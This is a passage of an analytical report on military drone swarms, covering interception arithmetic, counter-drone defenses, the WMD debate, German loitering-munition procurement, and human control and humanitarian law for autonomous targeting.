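Vesti reports that American military contractors have networks of more than 100 drones. This best matches OFFSET's final exercise at Fort Campbell, where one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical drones and a Northrop Grumman user controlled 174 "platforms", according to C4ISRNET (2022). Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* notes that Raytheon's group included ground vehicles, so fewer than 130 were in the air. Janes reported that both companies had hoped for more than 200 per operator.

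In roughly 20 minutes, Northrop's swarm detected about 600 "artifacts", pieces of information that DARPA had prepared for the event. That is about one every two seconds, too fast for a person to check each one.

Recent American events with more realistic conditions have been much smaller. The live-fire test at Camp Blanding in January 2026 used three drones. DefenseScoop reported that a Pentagon swarm event that summer required teams to fly at least four drones at once, from different makers. Teams may have flown more, but so low a minimum suggests that the organizers didn't expect hundreds.

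#### Requests and prizes

The figure of 500 comes from a request for information that DARPA (2026) published on 15 April. DARPA uses such requests to gather ideas from companies, without committing to buy anything. TWZ's *Drone Swarms Packed Into Unassuming Containers Sought By DARPA* describes the proposed containers, which would launch, recover and recharge drones for days at a time without people or GPS. Most existing container systems can only launch drones.

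TWZ describes swarms of up to 500 drones at once, but the request itself allows a group's "population" to reach 500, which could include drones that are recharging. The request also covers drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). Five hundred of the heaviest would weigh 300 tonnes, far too much for one shipping container, so the number makes more sense for small drones or several containers.

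The Pentagon has offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for many vehicles, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). DroneDJ (2026) reports that the contest has five phases, starting with code alone and ending with live demonstrations, and companies that fail a phase drop out. A search did not find any results from the contest.

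China's capabilities are harder to judge. MiGFlug's company blog says China has demonstrated a swarm system called Atlas, built around a ground vehicle called Swarm-2, but a search found no primary source. The test of 119 fixed-wing drones is better supported. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study published by the US Air Force, describes it. Kallenborn also counts displays of a thousand drones as swarms, although one of them, at the 2018 Winter Olympics, was a light show.

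### How many drones get through

A simple model shows why large swarms worry people like Römer. Suppose a defense has a 90 percent chance of stopping each drone, independent of the others. The chance of stopping all 18 drones is about 15 percent (0.9¹⁸), so at least one gets through 85 percent of the time. On average, 1.8 get through. With 500 drones the average is 50, and with 10,000 it is 1,000.

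This model favors the defender because it assumes unlimited ammunition. If the defender instead has 100 interceptors, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and sends each one after a different drone, they will stop 90 drones on average. That leaves an average of 410 from a swarm of 500, or 9,910 from a swarm of 10,000.

Against the 18 drones in the Vesti summary, though, the same defender could send five interceptors at each, and the chance that any drone survived would be less than 1 in 5,000. That defender would stop fewer than one in five of DARPA's 500.

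Against a large swarm, adding interceptors helps much more than improving them. If 100 interceptors stop 90 of 500 drones, making them all work perfectly would stop only ten more, while adding another 100 of the original quality would stop 90 more.

The assumption of independence matters too. A defense that stops every drone in nine attacks out of ten and none in the tenth, perhaps because its radar breaks down, still lets through an average of 1.8 of 18 drones. But the chance that any get through is 10 percent instead of 85, and when the defense fails, all 18 get through.

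The model also assumes that the whole swarm arrives before the defender can reload, and it counts drones that get through, not hits. If a quarter of the 410 drones hit something, in line with the Bundeswehr's apparent minimum hit rate for loitering munitions, the roughly 100 hits would still be disastrous for an airfield.

### Is there "no defence"?

David Petraeus, the former CIA director, went further than Römer, saying there is "no defence" against such swarms. A search did not find the context of his remark, so it is unclear how large a swarm he meant.

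It is too strong as a general claim. Kallenborn, who considers swarms a serious threat, lists guns, lasers, microwave weapons, jammers, nets and other drones among the possible defenses, and cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. But these systems may not work well, and Kallenborn calls the relative effectiveness of the defenses uncertain.

The evidence from small attacks is mixed. In January 2018, 13 drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped all of them, while a group that claimed responsibility said the drones had destroyed an air-defense launcher. Kallenborn found no independent confirmation of the group's claim. In a computer model Kallenborn cites, eight drones attacking an American destroyer scored about four hits, though jamming equipment that already existed could reduce the number significantly.

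#### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone usually stops one attacker at most, so the arithmetic above applies to it. Its advantage is its price. Scientific American puts the cost of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, so 500 of them cost at least $10 million. If the defender needed two interceptors for each Shahed, at the $1,200 that some Ukrainian models cost, they would cost $1.2 million in total. This assumes that a $1,200 model can catch a Shahed, and it leaves out the cost of radars and crews.

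The interceptor's price compares less favorably with that of the smallest drones. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, an essay for a national security audience, mentions attack drones that cost $500, less than half the price of the interceptor.

Armies are starting to buy interceptors in large numbers. Table.Media's *Drone warfare* reports that Quantum Systems and the Ukrainian manufacturer WIY Drones plan to supply 15,000 to Ukraine's National Guard. With a 90 percent success rate, 15,000 interceptors could stop nearly all of Yon's 10,000 drones if they were all near the attack, but they would be spread over a long front, and only those nearby could help.

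#### Guns, lasers and microwaves

Guns and lasers are cheap to fire. The British government has put the cost of a shot from its DragonFire laser at about £10. But a laser has to hold its beam on one drone at a time. If it reaches 3 kilometers and needs five seconds per drone, it can hit 18 drones in the 90 seconds they take to cross that distance at 120 kilometers an hour. One such laser might just cope with the number of drones reported in the European trials, but 500 drones would require about 28 lasers, all with a clear view.

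Microwave weapons are the best evidence against Petraeus's claim, because one burst can disable the electronics of many drones. The American manufacturer Epirus reported that its Leonidas system brought down 49 drones at once in an August 2025 demonstration. Thales led the development of a similar weapon in Britain, and the Ministry of Defence estimated its cost at 10 pence a shot. Both results come from organizations with an interest in the product, which tested it on ranges where they knew what to expect.

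TWZ points out that even powerful microwave weapons have very short ranges and work in only one direction at a time. They can protect an airfield or a power station, but not a whole border. Jamming covers more ground but, according to TWZ, may not work at all against autonomous drones.

#### Defenses that arrive late

Many of these defenses are not yet in place. Investment in counter-drone programs grew sixfold in 2025, but only a third of them are expected to deliver by 2030, according to a confidential EU report cited in Euronews' *Only a third of EU counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030* (October 2026). The report attributes this to fragmented procurement and an industry that struggles to keep up with changes in drones. The German brigade in Lithuania is supposed to have its reconnaissance and strike system in 2027, so the attack systems may well arrive before the defenses.

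Germany's defense minister, Boris Pistorius, had already admitted that the country was "really behind" on drone defense, according to DW's *How Germany plans to fix its drone problem* (2025). The United States is spending more. In September 2026 it announced ten counter-drone awards worth billions of dollars, but it had committed only $50 million, less than 1 percent of the total. The rest depends on Congress, according to Lawrence's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026).

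The claim that there is "no defence" is therefore wrong for 18 drones attacking a well-stocked base, but it is probably close to the truth for 500 drones attacking an ordinary European town or factory today.

### Whether a large swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Some writers argue that a large swarm could be a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), though Vesti's headline did not refer to one. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made this argument with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 video about a fictional attack by tiny drones that find their victims through facial recognition. Russell said autonomous weapons become WMD "because you can launch as many as you want".

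Kallenborn's study gives the most detailed version of the argument. It begins with the problem that nobody agrees on what a WMD is. An earlier researcher, Seth Carus, had found 20 definitions within the US government alone. Kallenborn therefore asks why governments treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a separate class, and finds three reasons:

1. They can kill very large numbers of people. A swarm can too, since 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass almost any threshold.
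2. They cannot spare civilians. This applies to a swarm only if it chooses its own targets, because software cannot reliably tell a rifle from a rake, or a farmer with a rifle from a soldier.
3. They kill in unusual ways, such as by disease or radiation. Swarms do not, because they use ordinary explosives and bullets.

Kallenborn concludes that only armed, fully autonomous swarms are WMD. A shorter version of the argument, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, defines "fully autonomous" as self-targeting and self-mobile. If a person chooses the targets, Kallenborn sees no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range munition. By this standard, the European strike systems would not be WMD, however large the swarm, provided their operators actually choose the targets.

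The WMD label would have legal effects because treaties already ban WMD from the seabed and from orbit. Kallenborn thinks the label could also justify new arms control agreements.

#### How much destruction

The first of the three reasons is weaker than it seems, because almost any weapon passes the threshold if an army uses enough of it. For example, artillery is not considered a WMD, even though ten thousand guns could destroy a city.

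Kallenborn's example also relies on large bombs, but the drones in the European trials are small. Ten thousand HX-2s with 4-kilogram payloads would carry 40 tonnes. That is about twice the yield of the smallest nuclear weapons on Kallenborn's scale, but less than 0.3 percent of the roughly 15,000 tonnes of the Hiroshima bomb. Weight alone understates the danger, since many small charges that each hit a person can kill more people than one large explosion. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, the announcement of a talk by Kallenborn, compares swarms to chemical weapons and "potentially" to low-yield nuclear weapons. That seems a fairer comparison than Hiroshima.

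Carus prefers a definition that the United Nations adopted in 1946, which covers future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to atomic, chemical or biological ones. Kallenborn rejects it as too loose, because a biological toxin can also be used against one person, as when an assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a ricin pellet.

#### If the software improves

The argument about civilians depends on how good the software is. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots could one day distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do, partly because they can accept more risk to themselves before firing. Kallenborn doubts this will happen soon but accepts that it might.

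A software update could then take a swarm out of the WMD category even if its explosives stayed the same. An inspector could count drones in a warehouse but would have trouble checking how well they recognize civilians. Location also matters, because a swarm that hunts warships on the open sea is much less likely to hit civilians than the same swarm over a city.

Some of this progress has come faster than Kallenborn's sources expected. Noel Sharkey, another roboticist quoted in the study, predicted in 2012 that machines might manage limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years. Software that can pick out a tank, as Helsing says the HX-2's can, arguably does this already. Recognizing that a soldier is wounded or surrendering is much harder.

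#### Arguments over the label

Other critics want to abandon the term WMD because, they argue, it lumps together very different weapons and helps governments justify wars. Kallenborn answers them in the 2020 study and again in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, which opens with President George W. Bush's words on the eve of the Iraq War, the best-known case of the misuse these critics fear.

In a 2012 poll about Syria, only 17 percent of Americans supported military involvement, but 63 percent did if the government used chemical weapons against its people. Kallenborn concludes that the weapons themselves change people's minds, even without the label. That is reasonable for chemical weapons, which people have feared for a century, but the poll is weak evidence about drones, where people's reactions might depend mostly on the label.

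Other writers extend the WMD label beyond Kallenborn's category. Weber (2023) argues in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* that autonomous weapons in general could be WMD, and that the military and the arms industry play this down by presenting them as precise and clean. The essay on drone WMDs claims that existing drones are enough for mass destruction. If that is right, drones don't need full autonomy to be WMD, and banning it would leave much of the danger in place.

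Kallenborn's argument is more useful as a warning about full autonomy than as a case for classifying swarms as WMD. Kallenborn concedes in the study that swarms are less lethal than traditional WMD and would make a poor deterrent, because far more defenses exist against drones than against nuclear weapons. *Swarming Drones*, a later book chapter by Kallenborn, keeps the WMD label but adds that swarms are vulnerable to attacks on their information and need a strong industrial base. An army that loses thousands of drones in one attack has to be able to replace them before the next.

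## Orders, money and factories

Germany's orders are the best evidence of whether Europe is buying enough drones to replace losses on that scale. It has signed framework contracts for loitering munitions with Helsing, Stark and the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, which together could be worth more than €6 billion. Britain and Sweden have announced larger drone budgets but no comparable quantities.

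The German parliament's budget committee approved €268 million each for Helsing and Stark on 25 February 2026 (Defense News, 2026). The quantities come from Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, and the ceilings come from budget documents that the Financial Times saw and DroneXL (2026) summarized. The figures for Rheinmetall, the third supplier, come from its *Major order worth billions* (2026) and DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026).

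| Buyer | Company and product | Quantity | First order | Maximum | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Helsing, HX-2 | 4,300 | €268 million | €1.46 billion | First units planned for late 2026 |
| Germany | Stark, Virtus | 2,200 | €268 million | €2.86 billion | First units planned for late 2026 |
| Germany | Rheinmetall, FV-014 | About 2,500 | About €300 million | Almost €2.4 billion | From the first half of 2027 |
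| Germany | Quantum Systems, Twister | 147 | Unclear | 747 systems | Unclear |
| Germany, for Ukraine | Auterion Airlogix, Seth-X and Anubis | More than 5,000 | About €300 million (unconfirmed) | Unclear | By mid-2027 |
| Germany, for Ukraine | Helsing, HX-2 | 6,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Several hundred a month in January 2026 |
| Meta Bureau, Ukraine | Swarmer, software | More than 16,000 licenses | $2.9 million | $13.3 million | Unclear |

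The Twister is a reconnaissance drone, and its figures come from a weaker source, Sacra's *Quantum Systems wins Bundeswehr Twister framework*. Shephard Media's *Germany confirms loitering munitions contracts for its armed forces* reports that the 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine were already in production in April 2025.

### How much of the money is committed

Headlines about Stark's contract often use the figure of €2.86 billion, but Germany has committed far less. Four different amounts are involved:

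- €2.86 billion is the most the framework contract could be worth.
- €1 billion is the limit that parliament has set for now.
- €268 million is the planned first order, for 2,200 drones. A Stark manager put it at €275 million in September.
- An unpublished and presumably much smaller amount pays for the drones used in qualification, the formal tests that a weapon must pass before the army accepts it.

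Only the last was a firm order by 19 November, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), which cites the trade publication hartpunkt. The same applies to Helsing. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026) for the February meeting listed a "series procurement" of loitering munitions, but parliament allowed the army to buy the series only after the drones qualify.

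Accounts differ on whether the ministry has to return to parliament for orders after the first but within the €1 billion limit. Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that it has to do so only for orders beyond the limit. According to Großwald's account of the February vote, it has to do so for every further order.

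The ministry is buying the munitions before their makers have finished developing them, and it plans for development to continue after delivery. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr*, explains that purchase, testing and training run in parallel to save time. German law also classifies the munitions as ammunition, not aircraft, so they don't need an aviation certificate.

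This is risky, but the contracts limit the government's losses. It can withdraw if a company fails qualification, and it hired three companies partly in case one never reaches series production. That seems sensible given the misses by Virtus and the HX-2's early record in Ukraine. Andreas Schwarz, a Social Democrat on the budget committee, told Defense News that having three suppliers would also let lawmakers direct later funding to the best products.

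#### What a drone costs

If the planned quantities are right, Germany would pay about €62,000 for each HX-2 and €122,000 for each Virtus. Stark's Josef Kranawetvogl put the price of a Virtus at under €100,000, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr*. Tax could explain some of the difference, as could any training equipment or spare parts in the contract.

The Financial Times said it was "not clear" why Stark's ceiling was almost twice as high as Helsing's despite Stark's failed trials, DroneXL reports. The difference in drone prices may explain it. Stark's €2.86 billion would buy about 23,400 Virtus drones at €122,000 each, and Helsing's €1.46 billion would buy about the same number of HX-2s at €62,000 each. The ministry was probably planning for equal numbers of drones from the two companies, not showing more confidence in Stark.

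Kranawetvogl argued that the drones are a bargain because a tank costs several million euros. According to hartpunkt, the Bundeswehr apparently expects a 25 percent hit rate in combat. At that rate, a hit takes four drones on average and costs about €250,000 with the HX-2 or almost €500,000 with Virtus. Either amount is still low compared with the price of a tank, but not with that of a truck.

### How long the drones would last

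Germany's first orders from the three companies add up to about 9,000 loitering munitions. That would be enough for 18 attacks with 500 drones each, or more attacks with fewer drones. If a quarter of the munitions hit their targets, there would be about 2,250 hits in total.

Two public figures give an idea of the need, but they count different things.

Germany has a reported target of 8,300 "drone systems". The figure comes from an August 2025 Bloomberg headline that appears in RUSI's *German Military Targets 8,300 Drone Systems, Lagging NATO Allies* (2025). A drone system can be a single aircraft or several with a control station, and it is unclear which the target counts. A search found no updated target. The 9,000 loitering munitions now planned would exceed 8,300 on their own, but the target may not include such weapons. It would exclude them if it followed the legal classification that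 Wiegold describes.

Tollast told Bloomberg, in a remark RUSI reprints, that an army fighting a war like Ukraine's would use up a few thousand small drones and loitering munitions within days. That is probably right if the army relies on them as heavily as Ukraine does.

Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defense commissioner, estimated that a wider war would require three million drones a year. That is about 8,200 a day, a rate at which Germany's 9,000 munitions would last roughly 26 hours. But most of the three million would presumably be small, cheap drones such as FPVs. Three million HX-2s would cost about €187 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for the same number of drones at $500 each. Germany would need far fewer of the weapons it is ordering, which can fly 100 kilometers.

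A fairer comparison is with Ukraine's use of a similar weapon, the Hornet loitering munition. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 of them in the summer of 2026. At that rate, the three German orders together would not have lasted the summer, and Ukraine also had many other drones to use.

At the prices of the first orders, the maximum value of the framework contracts would pay for about 67,000 munitions from the three companies. That stockpile would be large enough for mass use, but parliament has not approved the full amount, and some of the drones might be obsolete by the time the last ones arrived.

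### Factories between orders

Terhorst warns in the RUSI commentary on swarm software that most European armies buy only enough drones for training, so companies struggle to keep their factories, suppliers and skilled workers. Europe could then lose the ability to make many drones quickly in a war, which is the main advantage of cheap drones.

Germany's orders go beyond training, but the companies must decide how much factory capacity to build without knowing how many drones Germany will buy. Stark (2026) says it will deliver "several thousand" munitions within two years of qualification. If that means the first 2,200, it needs to build about 92 a month. If Germany ordered all 23,400 drones in the framework for delivery from 2027 through 2029, Stark would need to build 650 a month. A factory built for 650 a month would be mostly idle if parliament stopped after the first order, while one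 built for 92 would be far too small for the full framework.

For now, Ukrainian demand fills part of the gap. Helsing said in January that it was delivering several hundred HX-2s a month to Ukraine. At 400 a month, it could build Germany's first 4,300 in about 11 months. The Auterion Airlogix joint venture has to average roughly 500 drones a month to finish its order for Ukraine on time. Stark has other European customers, as well as production sites in Britain, Sweden and Greece and two more near Kyiv. But if the war ended, much of this demand would disappear, and the companies would depend on the peacetime orders that Terhorst considers too small.

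All these rates are far below the 250,000 drones a month across Europe that Kubilius's estimate would require. Ukraine's experience suggests that volume is more realistic for simple FPV drones than for loitering munitions. The SkyFall and Auterion order alone covers 50,000 FPV drones.

#### Investors' money

Private investors have paid for some of the capacity that governments have not. Helsing announced a €600 million funding round in June 2025, more than twice the value of its planned first series order from Germany. The Financial Times reported that the round valued the company at €12 billion, about 45 times the value of that order. The valuation may be out of date, and it reflects what investors expect the company to earn, not money it can spend on factories.

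Sacra puts Quantum Systems' revenue at $330 million a year, up 161 percent. Stark, which was founded in 2024 and has 750 employees, does not disclose its revenue or whether it is profitable.

Terhorst thinks this influx of capital may have fixed some of the usual failures of the defense market. Companies can now develop products before a government orders them, because they can sell to many countries. This works better for software than for factories, because a company can sell a program that one army rejects to another at little extra cost, but it must keep paying rent and wages for an idle production line.

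Private funding can also cause political trouble. Before the February vote, critics objected to Stark because the American investor Peter Thiel owns part of it. Defense Minister Boris Pistorius said Thiel held less than 10 percent and had no access to the company's operations, and Stark confirmed this in writing.

### Civilian factories and Chinese parts

Terhorst proposes spreading production across civilian industry in a crisis instead of paying for idle factories. Cheap drones are simpler than missiles and use more commercial parts, so makers of household appliances or car parts could switch to making drones, or at least some of their components, especially if the army's software is open.

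The proposal to use civilian factories makes sense for airframes, wiring and final assembly. It is harder to apply to warheads, since an appliance factory isn't equipped to handle explosives. Specialized companies would have to make the warheads, and if they could supply only 10,000 a month, that would limit the number of armed drones even if civilian factories could build 100,000 airframes.

Civilian factories also take time to switch to making drones. If an army used 1,000 drones a day and these factories needed six months to start delivering, the army would need about 180,000 drones in storage, 20 times the number in Germany's three initial orders. Relying on civilian production would therefore reduce the need for idle factories but make the stockpile more important. Practice runs in peacetime could shorten the delay. For example, a government could pay a car-parts company to build a few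 hundred drones each year, so that it already had the tools and trained workers.

The biggest weakness is the supply of parts. Terhorst says the idea depends on "the availability of raw materials and components", many of which come from China. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and most of the rare-earth magnets used in small electric motors, and in 2025 it restricted exports of some of these magnets.

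Adding civilian factories would not solve this problem, because they would need the same parts. Building 250,000 quadcopters a month, with four motors each, would take a million motors a month. If China stopped exporting the magnets used in these motors during a war, adding assembly lines would not prevent a shortage, and the companies' civilian products might run short too. An export ban is a realistic possibility because China has already helped Russia obtain microelectronics, according to Bendett of CNA.

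Rheinmetall says it develops and makes the FV-014 entirely in the EU. Making it there protects the assembly line from an export ban, but the statement does not cover where the magnets, battery cells and chips come from. To know whether a European drone could still be built without Chinese supplies, a buyer would have to trace each part back to its raw materials.

Stockpiling parts would partly solve the problem. Motors and magnets become obsolete more slowly than complete drones, and a company could use them in whatever model the army wanted at the time. This would answer the Swedish army chief's objection to storing 100,000 drones. Batteries are harder to stockpile because they lose capacity with age, but a manufacturer could use the older ones in civilian products and replace them. In the longer run, Europe would need its own magnet and battery factories, which, like drone factories, would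 need steady peacetime customers.

### Buying together

Joint orders could give factories steadier work. Suppose 18 countries each needed 500 loitering munitions a year for training. A factory supplying one country would build about 42 a month, while one supplying all 18 would build 750.

Eighteen European countries are working together on loitering munitions, but Germany's big contracts are national purchases. Germany chose three companies partly to protect itself if one failed, and the 18 countries would lose that protection if they jointly bought a single design. They would also have to agree on a range, a warhead and a price, and governments with their own drone makers would want some of the work done at home. A reasonable compromise would be to share two or three designs that all use the same batteries, motors and radio standards.

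The EU-Ukraine Drone Alliance held its first meeting in Brussels in September 2026. *For first time, Ukraine's drone makers and Europe's arms firms have joined* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that its members are 18 companies rather than countries. They want to build drones and counter-drone systems together and make Ukraine's combat-tested industry part of Europe's.

The alliance could help with production, since Ukrainian companies know how to build drones in large numbers and change them quickly when Russia finds a countermeasure. Companies can share designs and factories, but they still need governments to place orders.

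### Drones or swarm software

Most of the money in these orders pays for drones that can each attack alone. Public descriptions of the Helsing and Stark contracts do not mention a separate purchase of software for coordinating drones.

The munitions may still gain some ability to work together. According to DefenseMirror, Rheinmetall designed the FV-014 so that one operator can control several at once, with shared planning and communication, though this describes the design rather than test results. Germany's contract also has "innovation clauses" that keep the technology up to date. The army could therefore get swarm functions through an update to drones it already owns, much as Auterion plans in Ukraine.

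Stark's planned swarms may be small. Kranawetvogl told dpa that one operator can control several Virtus drones and that drones usually fly "as swarms" of two, three or four. If the first drone breaks the protective cage around a tank, the second can hit the tank itself. This takes good timing, but an operator could manage it by sending the drones a few seconds apart, even if the drones exchanged no messages.

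A few contracts pay for software directly. Meta Bureau ordered software licenses from Swarmer, although they cover autonomous flight in general and not only swarms. Britain's Software Defined Swarms contract comes closest to an order for swarm software, but it pays for a test bed.

Germany has also bought mission software, MissionOSBw, from Helsing. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) reports that Helsing gave the first version to the German procurement office as source code, which programmers can read and change. The state owns the software, which is one of Terhorst's protections against vendor lock-in. But the software is for an uncrewed combat aircraft project, not for the thousands of loitering munitions.

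Price is probably not the main reason that armies buy so little swarm software. A Swarmer license costs about $180, less than 1 percent of the price of an HX-2. Even at ten times that price, full swarm software for all 9,000 German munitions would cost about $16 million (some €14 million), roughly the price of 110 Virtus drones. Testing would cost more, since an army would have to fly many groups of drones under jamming, and lose some of them, before it could trust the software in combat.

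## Human control over strikes and the law

In January 2026, at a test range in Sweden, a small drone spotted several objects, rated an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. No person chose the vehicle or approved the attack. Amir reported the test in September. In most of the European trials, however, a person chose the target or at least gave the order to attack.

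### What people decided in Sweden

The drone was BAE Systems' ALMA, with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, according to InternetUA, which retells Amir's article in Ukrainian. People set the mission and its limits, then pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with the radio link up throughout but did not intervene. According to Amir's headline, the drone relied on a human-drawn map, which presumably marked where it could search and attack.

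The headline also calls the AI "NATO-backed". NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, selected Scaleout in February 2025 for a project on reconnaissance drones, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). NATO therefore supports the company, but there is no sign that the alliance commissioned or approved the strike.

Scaleout's account differs from the press reports. Its *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a test at −18°C in Karlskoga, in which software found, ranked and pursued targets without an operator. It does not mention a map or a bomb. The drone was an Airolit S1, and the targets were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* links an "ALMA Demo" to BAE's Winter Demo 2026, a three-day event in Karlskoga, so the accounts may describe two flights at the same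 event. InternetUA notes that BAE's press release on the event did not mention a hit. The evidence that the software can choose a target is therefore stronger than the evidence for this strike.

According to Scaleout, people decide in advance which kinds of object matter most for the mission, and the software then scores everything the drone detects. The drone pursues whatever scores highest. If something more valuable comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval.

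Suppose a launcher is worth 10 points and a radar vehicle is worth 6, and the software multiplies the points by its confidence in the identification. A radar vehicle identified with 95 percent confidence scores 5.7, but a logging truck mistaken for a launcher with 60 percent confidence scores 6 and becomes the target. Whoever set the points would have caused that attack without knowing the truck was there. A rule to ignore anything identified with less than 90 percent confidence would prevent the attack, but Scaleout has not published its weights or thresholds.

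The ALMA drone acted as an autonomous weapon system when it chose its own target, but it was not the first to do so. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. Harpy looks for radar signals, which an ordinary truck does not emit, while a drone that relies on a camera has to tell military trucks from civilian ones that may look much the same.

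### Three forms of authorization

A person can authorize strikes in three main ways, which differ in how much that person knows about the targets:

| Form | What the person approves | What the software decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike | One particular target | How to reach it | The HX-2, as Helsing describes it |
| A group of strikes | Several targets at once | How to reach them, and perhaps which drone takes which | The trial in Wales |
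| Area and target type | A description of what to attack, and where | Which objects fit the description, and when to strike | The Swedish test |

The second form covers very different degrees of control. An operator who studies 18 pictures and then presses one button has checked as much as one who presses it 18 times, but an operator who sees only a symbol marked "armored column" has approved little more than a description.

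With the third form, a lot depends on the limits on time and area. A commander who allows attacks on tanks for 20 minutes, in an area of 2 by 2 kilometers that a reconnaissance drone has just filmed, has a fairly good idea of what the drones will find. A commander who allows them for six hours in an area of 50 by 50 kilometers, which is 625 times as large, is mostly guessing.

Norway's defense research institute, FFI, has supplied the country's army with swarm software. In FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, the researcher Bjerknes explains that the operator decides what should happen and the software determines how. This division works well in Bjerknes's example, in which a swarm finds all the enemy targets in an area and the operator then decides what to do about them. It works less well for an order such as "destroy the launchers in this valley", because the software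 then decides which vehicles are launchers, and therefore who is killed.

### Eighteen approvals in one minute

If 18 drones are to strike within a minute and one operator approves each strike during that minute, the operator has 3.3 seconds for each decision. In that time, the operator has to find the vehicle in the picture, judge what it is, look for people nearby and respond. The Patriot crews who failed to stop their system from shooting down friendly jets had roughly 15 seconds.

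An operator who can approve all 18 strikes with one button still has only a minute to look at 18 pictures. Spending 20 seconds on each picture within that minute would take six operators, which would eliminate much of the labor savings expected from swarms.

The operator could also divide the time unevenly. If 12 of the targets are obviously tanks and take a second each, 48 seconds remain for the other six, or 8 seconds each. This is probably the most practical solution, but someone has to sort the easy cases from the hard ones before the minute starts. If software does the sorting, the targets it misidentifies with high confidence, which are its most dangerous mistakes, get only one second each.

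### How many targets would be civilian

Suppose a swarm searches an area with 200 vehicles, 18 of them military. Its software recognizes 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones. These rates are assumed, not measured from any company's product.

The software flags about 17 military vehicles (0.95 × 18 = 17.1) and about 9 civilian ones (0.05 × 182 = 9.1). About 35 percent of the flagged vehicles are therefore civilian, even though the software classifies about 95 percent of vehicles correctly. As in the earlier example with 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, this happens because civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. If 18 drones each attacked a different flagged vehicle, chosen at random, about six would hit civilian vehicles.

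An operator could remove many of these errors but would have to check 26 flagged vehicles instead of 18, with only 2.3 seconds for each. If the operator catches 80 percent of the false alarms and never rejects a real target, the civilian share of approved targets falls to about 10 percent. If fatigue or habit reduces the catch rate to 30 percent, the civilian share is 27 percent.

Changing the situation can matter more than checking harder:

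| Situation | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 17.1 | 9.1 | 35% |
| Two drones must agree, with independent errors | 16.2 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Only 2 civilian vehicles in the area | 17.1 | 0.1 | Less than 1% |
| False-alarm rate of 10 percent | 17.1 | 18.2 | 52% |

The second row shows an advantage of swarms, since a single drone cannot have another drone check the target from a different angle. But the 3 percent figure is too optimistic because the drones' errors are not independent. Drones that run the same software will often make the same mistake about the same truck.

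The third row shows why the choice of area matters. Software that would be reckless to use on a busy road could be fairly safe on a stretch of front that civilians have left. But someone has to know that they have left, and the drone's software can't be relied on to detect this.

### What humanitarian law requires

The main rules for attacks by autonomous drone swarms are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of the same rules. The treaty does not mention autonomous weapons. It imposes duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and those duties remain when software chooses the target.

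The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. They must do everything feasible to verify a target and, if in doubt, treat a person as a civilian. The law sets no permitted error rate, and an honest mistake is not automatically a crime. But a commander who knew that 35 percent of flagged vehicles were civilian could hardly treat a flag as sufficient verification. If the share were below 1 percent, the commander would have a much stronger argument for having done what was feasible.

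Distinction also depends on a person's actions and condition. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. Software that recognizes a tank may not detect its crew climbing out with their hands up.

Proportionality applies even when the software has identified the target correctly. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Suppose an armored engineering vehicle like the one in the Swedish test is parked beside a bus. Software might count the passengers and estimate the blast, but the vehicle's military value depends on the battle. A fixed score for "engineering vehicle" would be the same whether the vehicle is about to clear a minefield for an assault or is waiting for repairs.

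Britain, France and Germany have declared that they judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, so they could weigh a swarm's 18 coordinated strikes together. But if three drones dive at the same vehicle and the first destroys it, the other two add no military advantage and still endanger anyone nearby. The ability to recognize a destroyed target therefore matters for the law as well as for saving ammunition, and the HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk found that ability lacking.

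Attackers must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An operator who has lost the link to the drone cannot do this. An expiry time would help, because a drone whose authorization lapses after ten minutes cannot attack an hour later in a changed situation. Even so, a bus traveling at 60 kilometers an hour could be 10 kilometers away when the attack is authorized and beside the target as the ten minutes end.

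#### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

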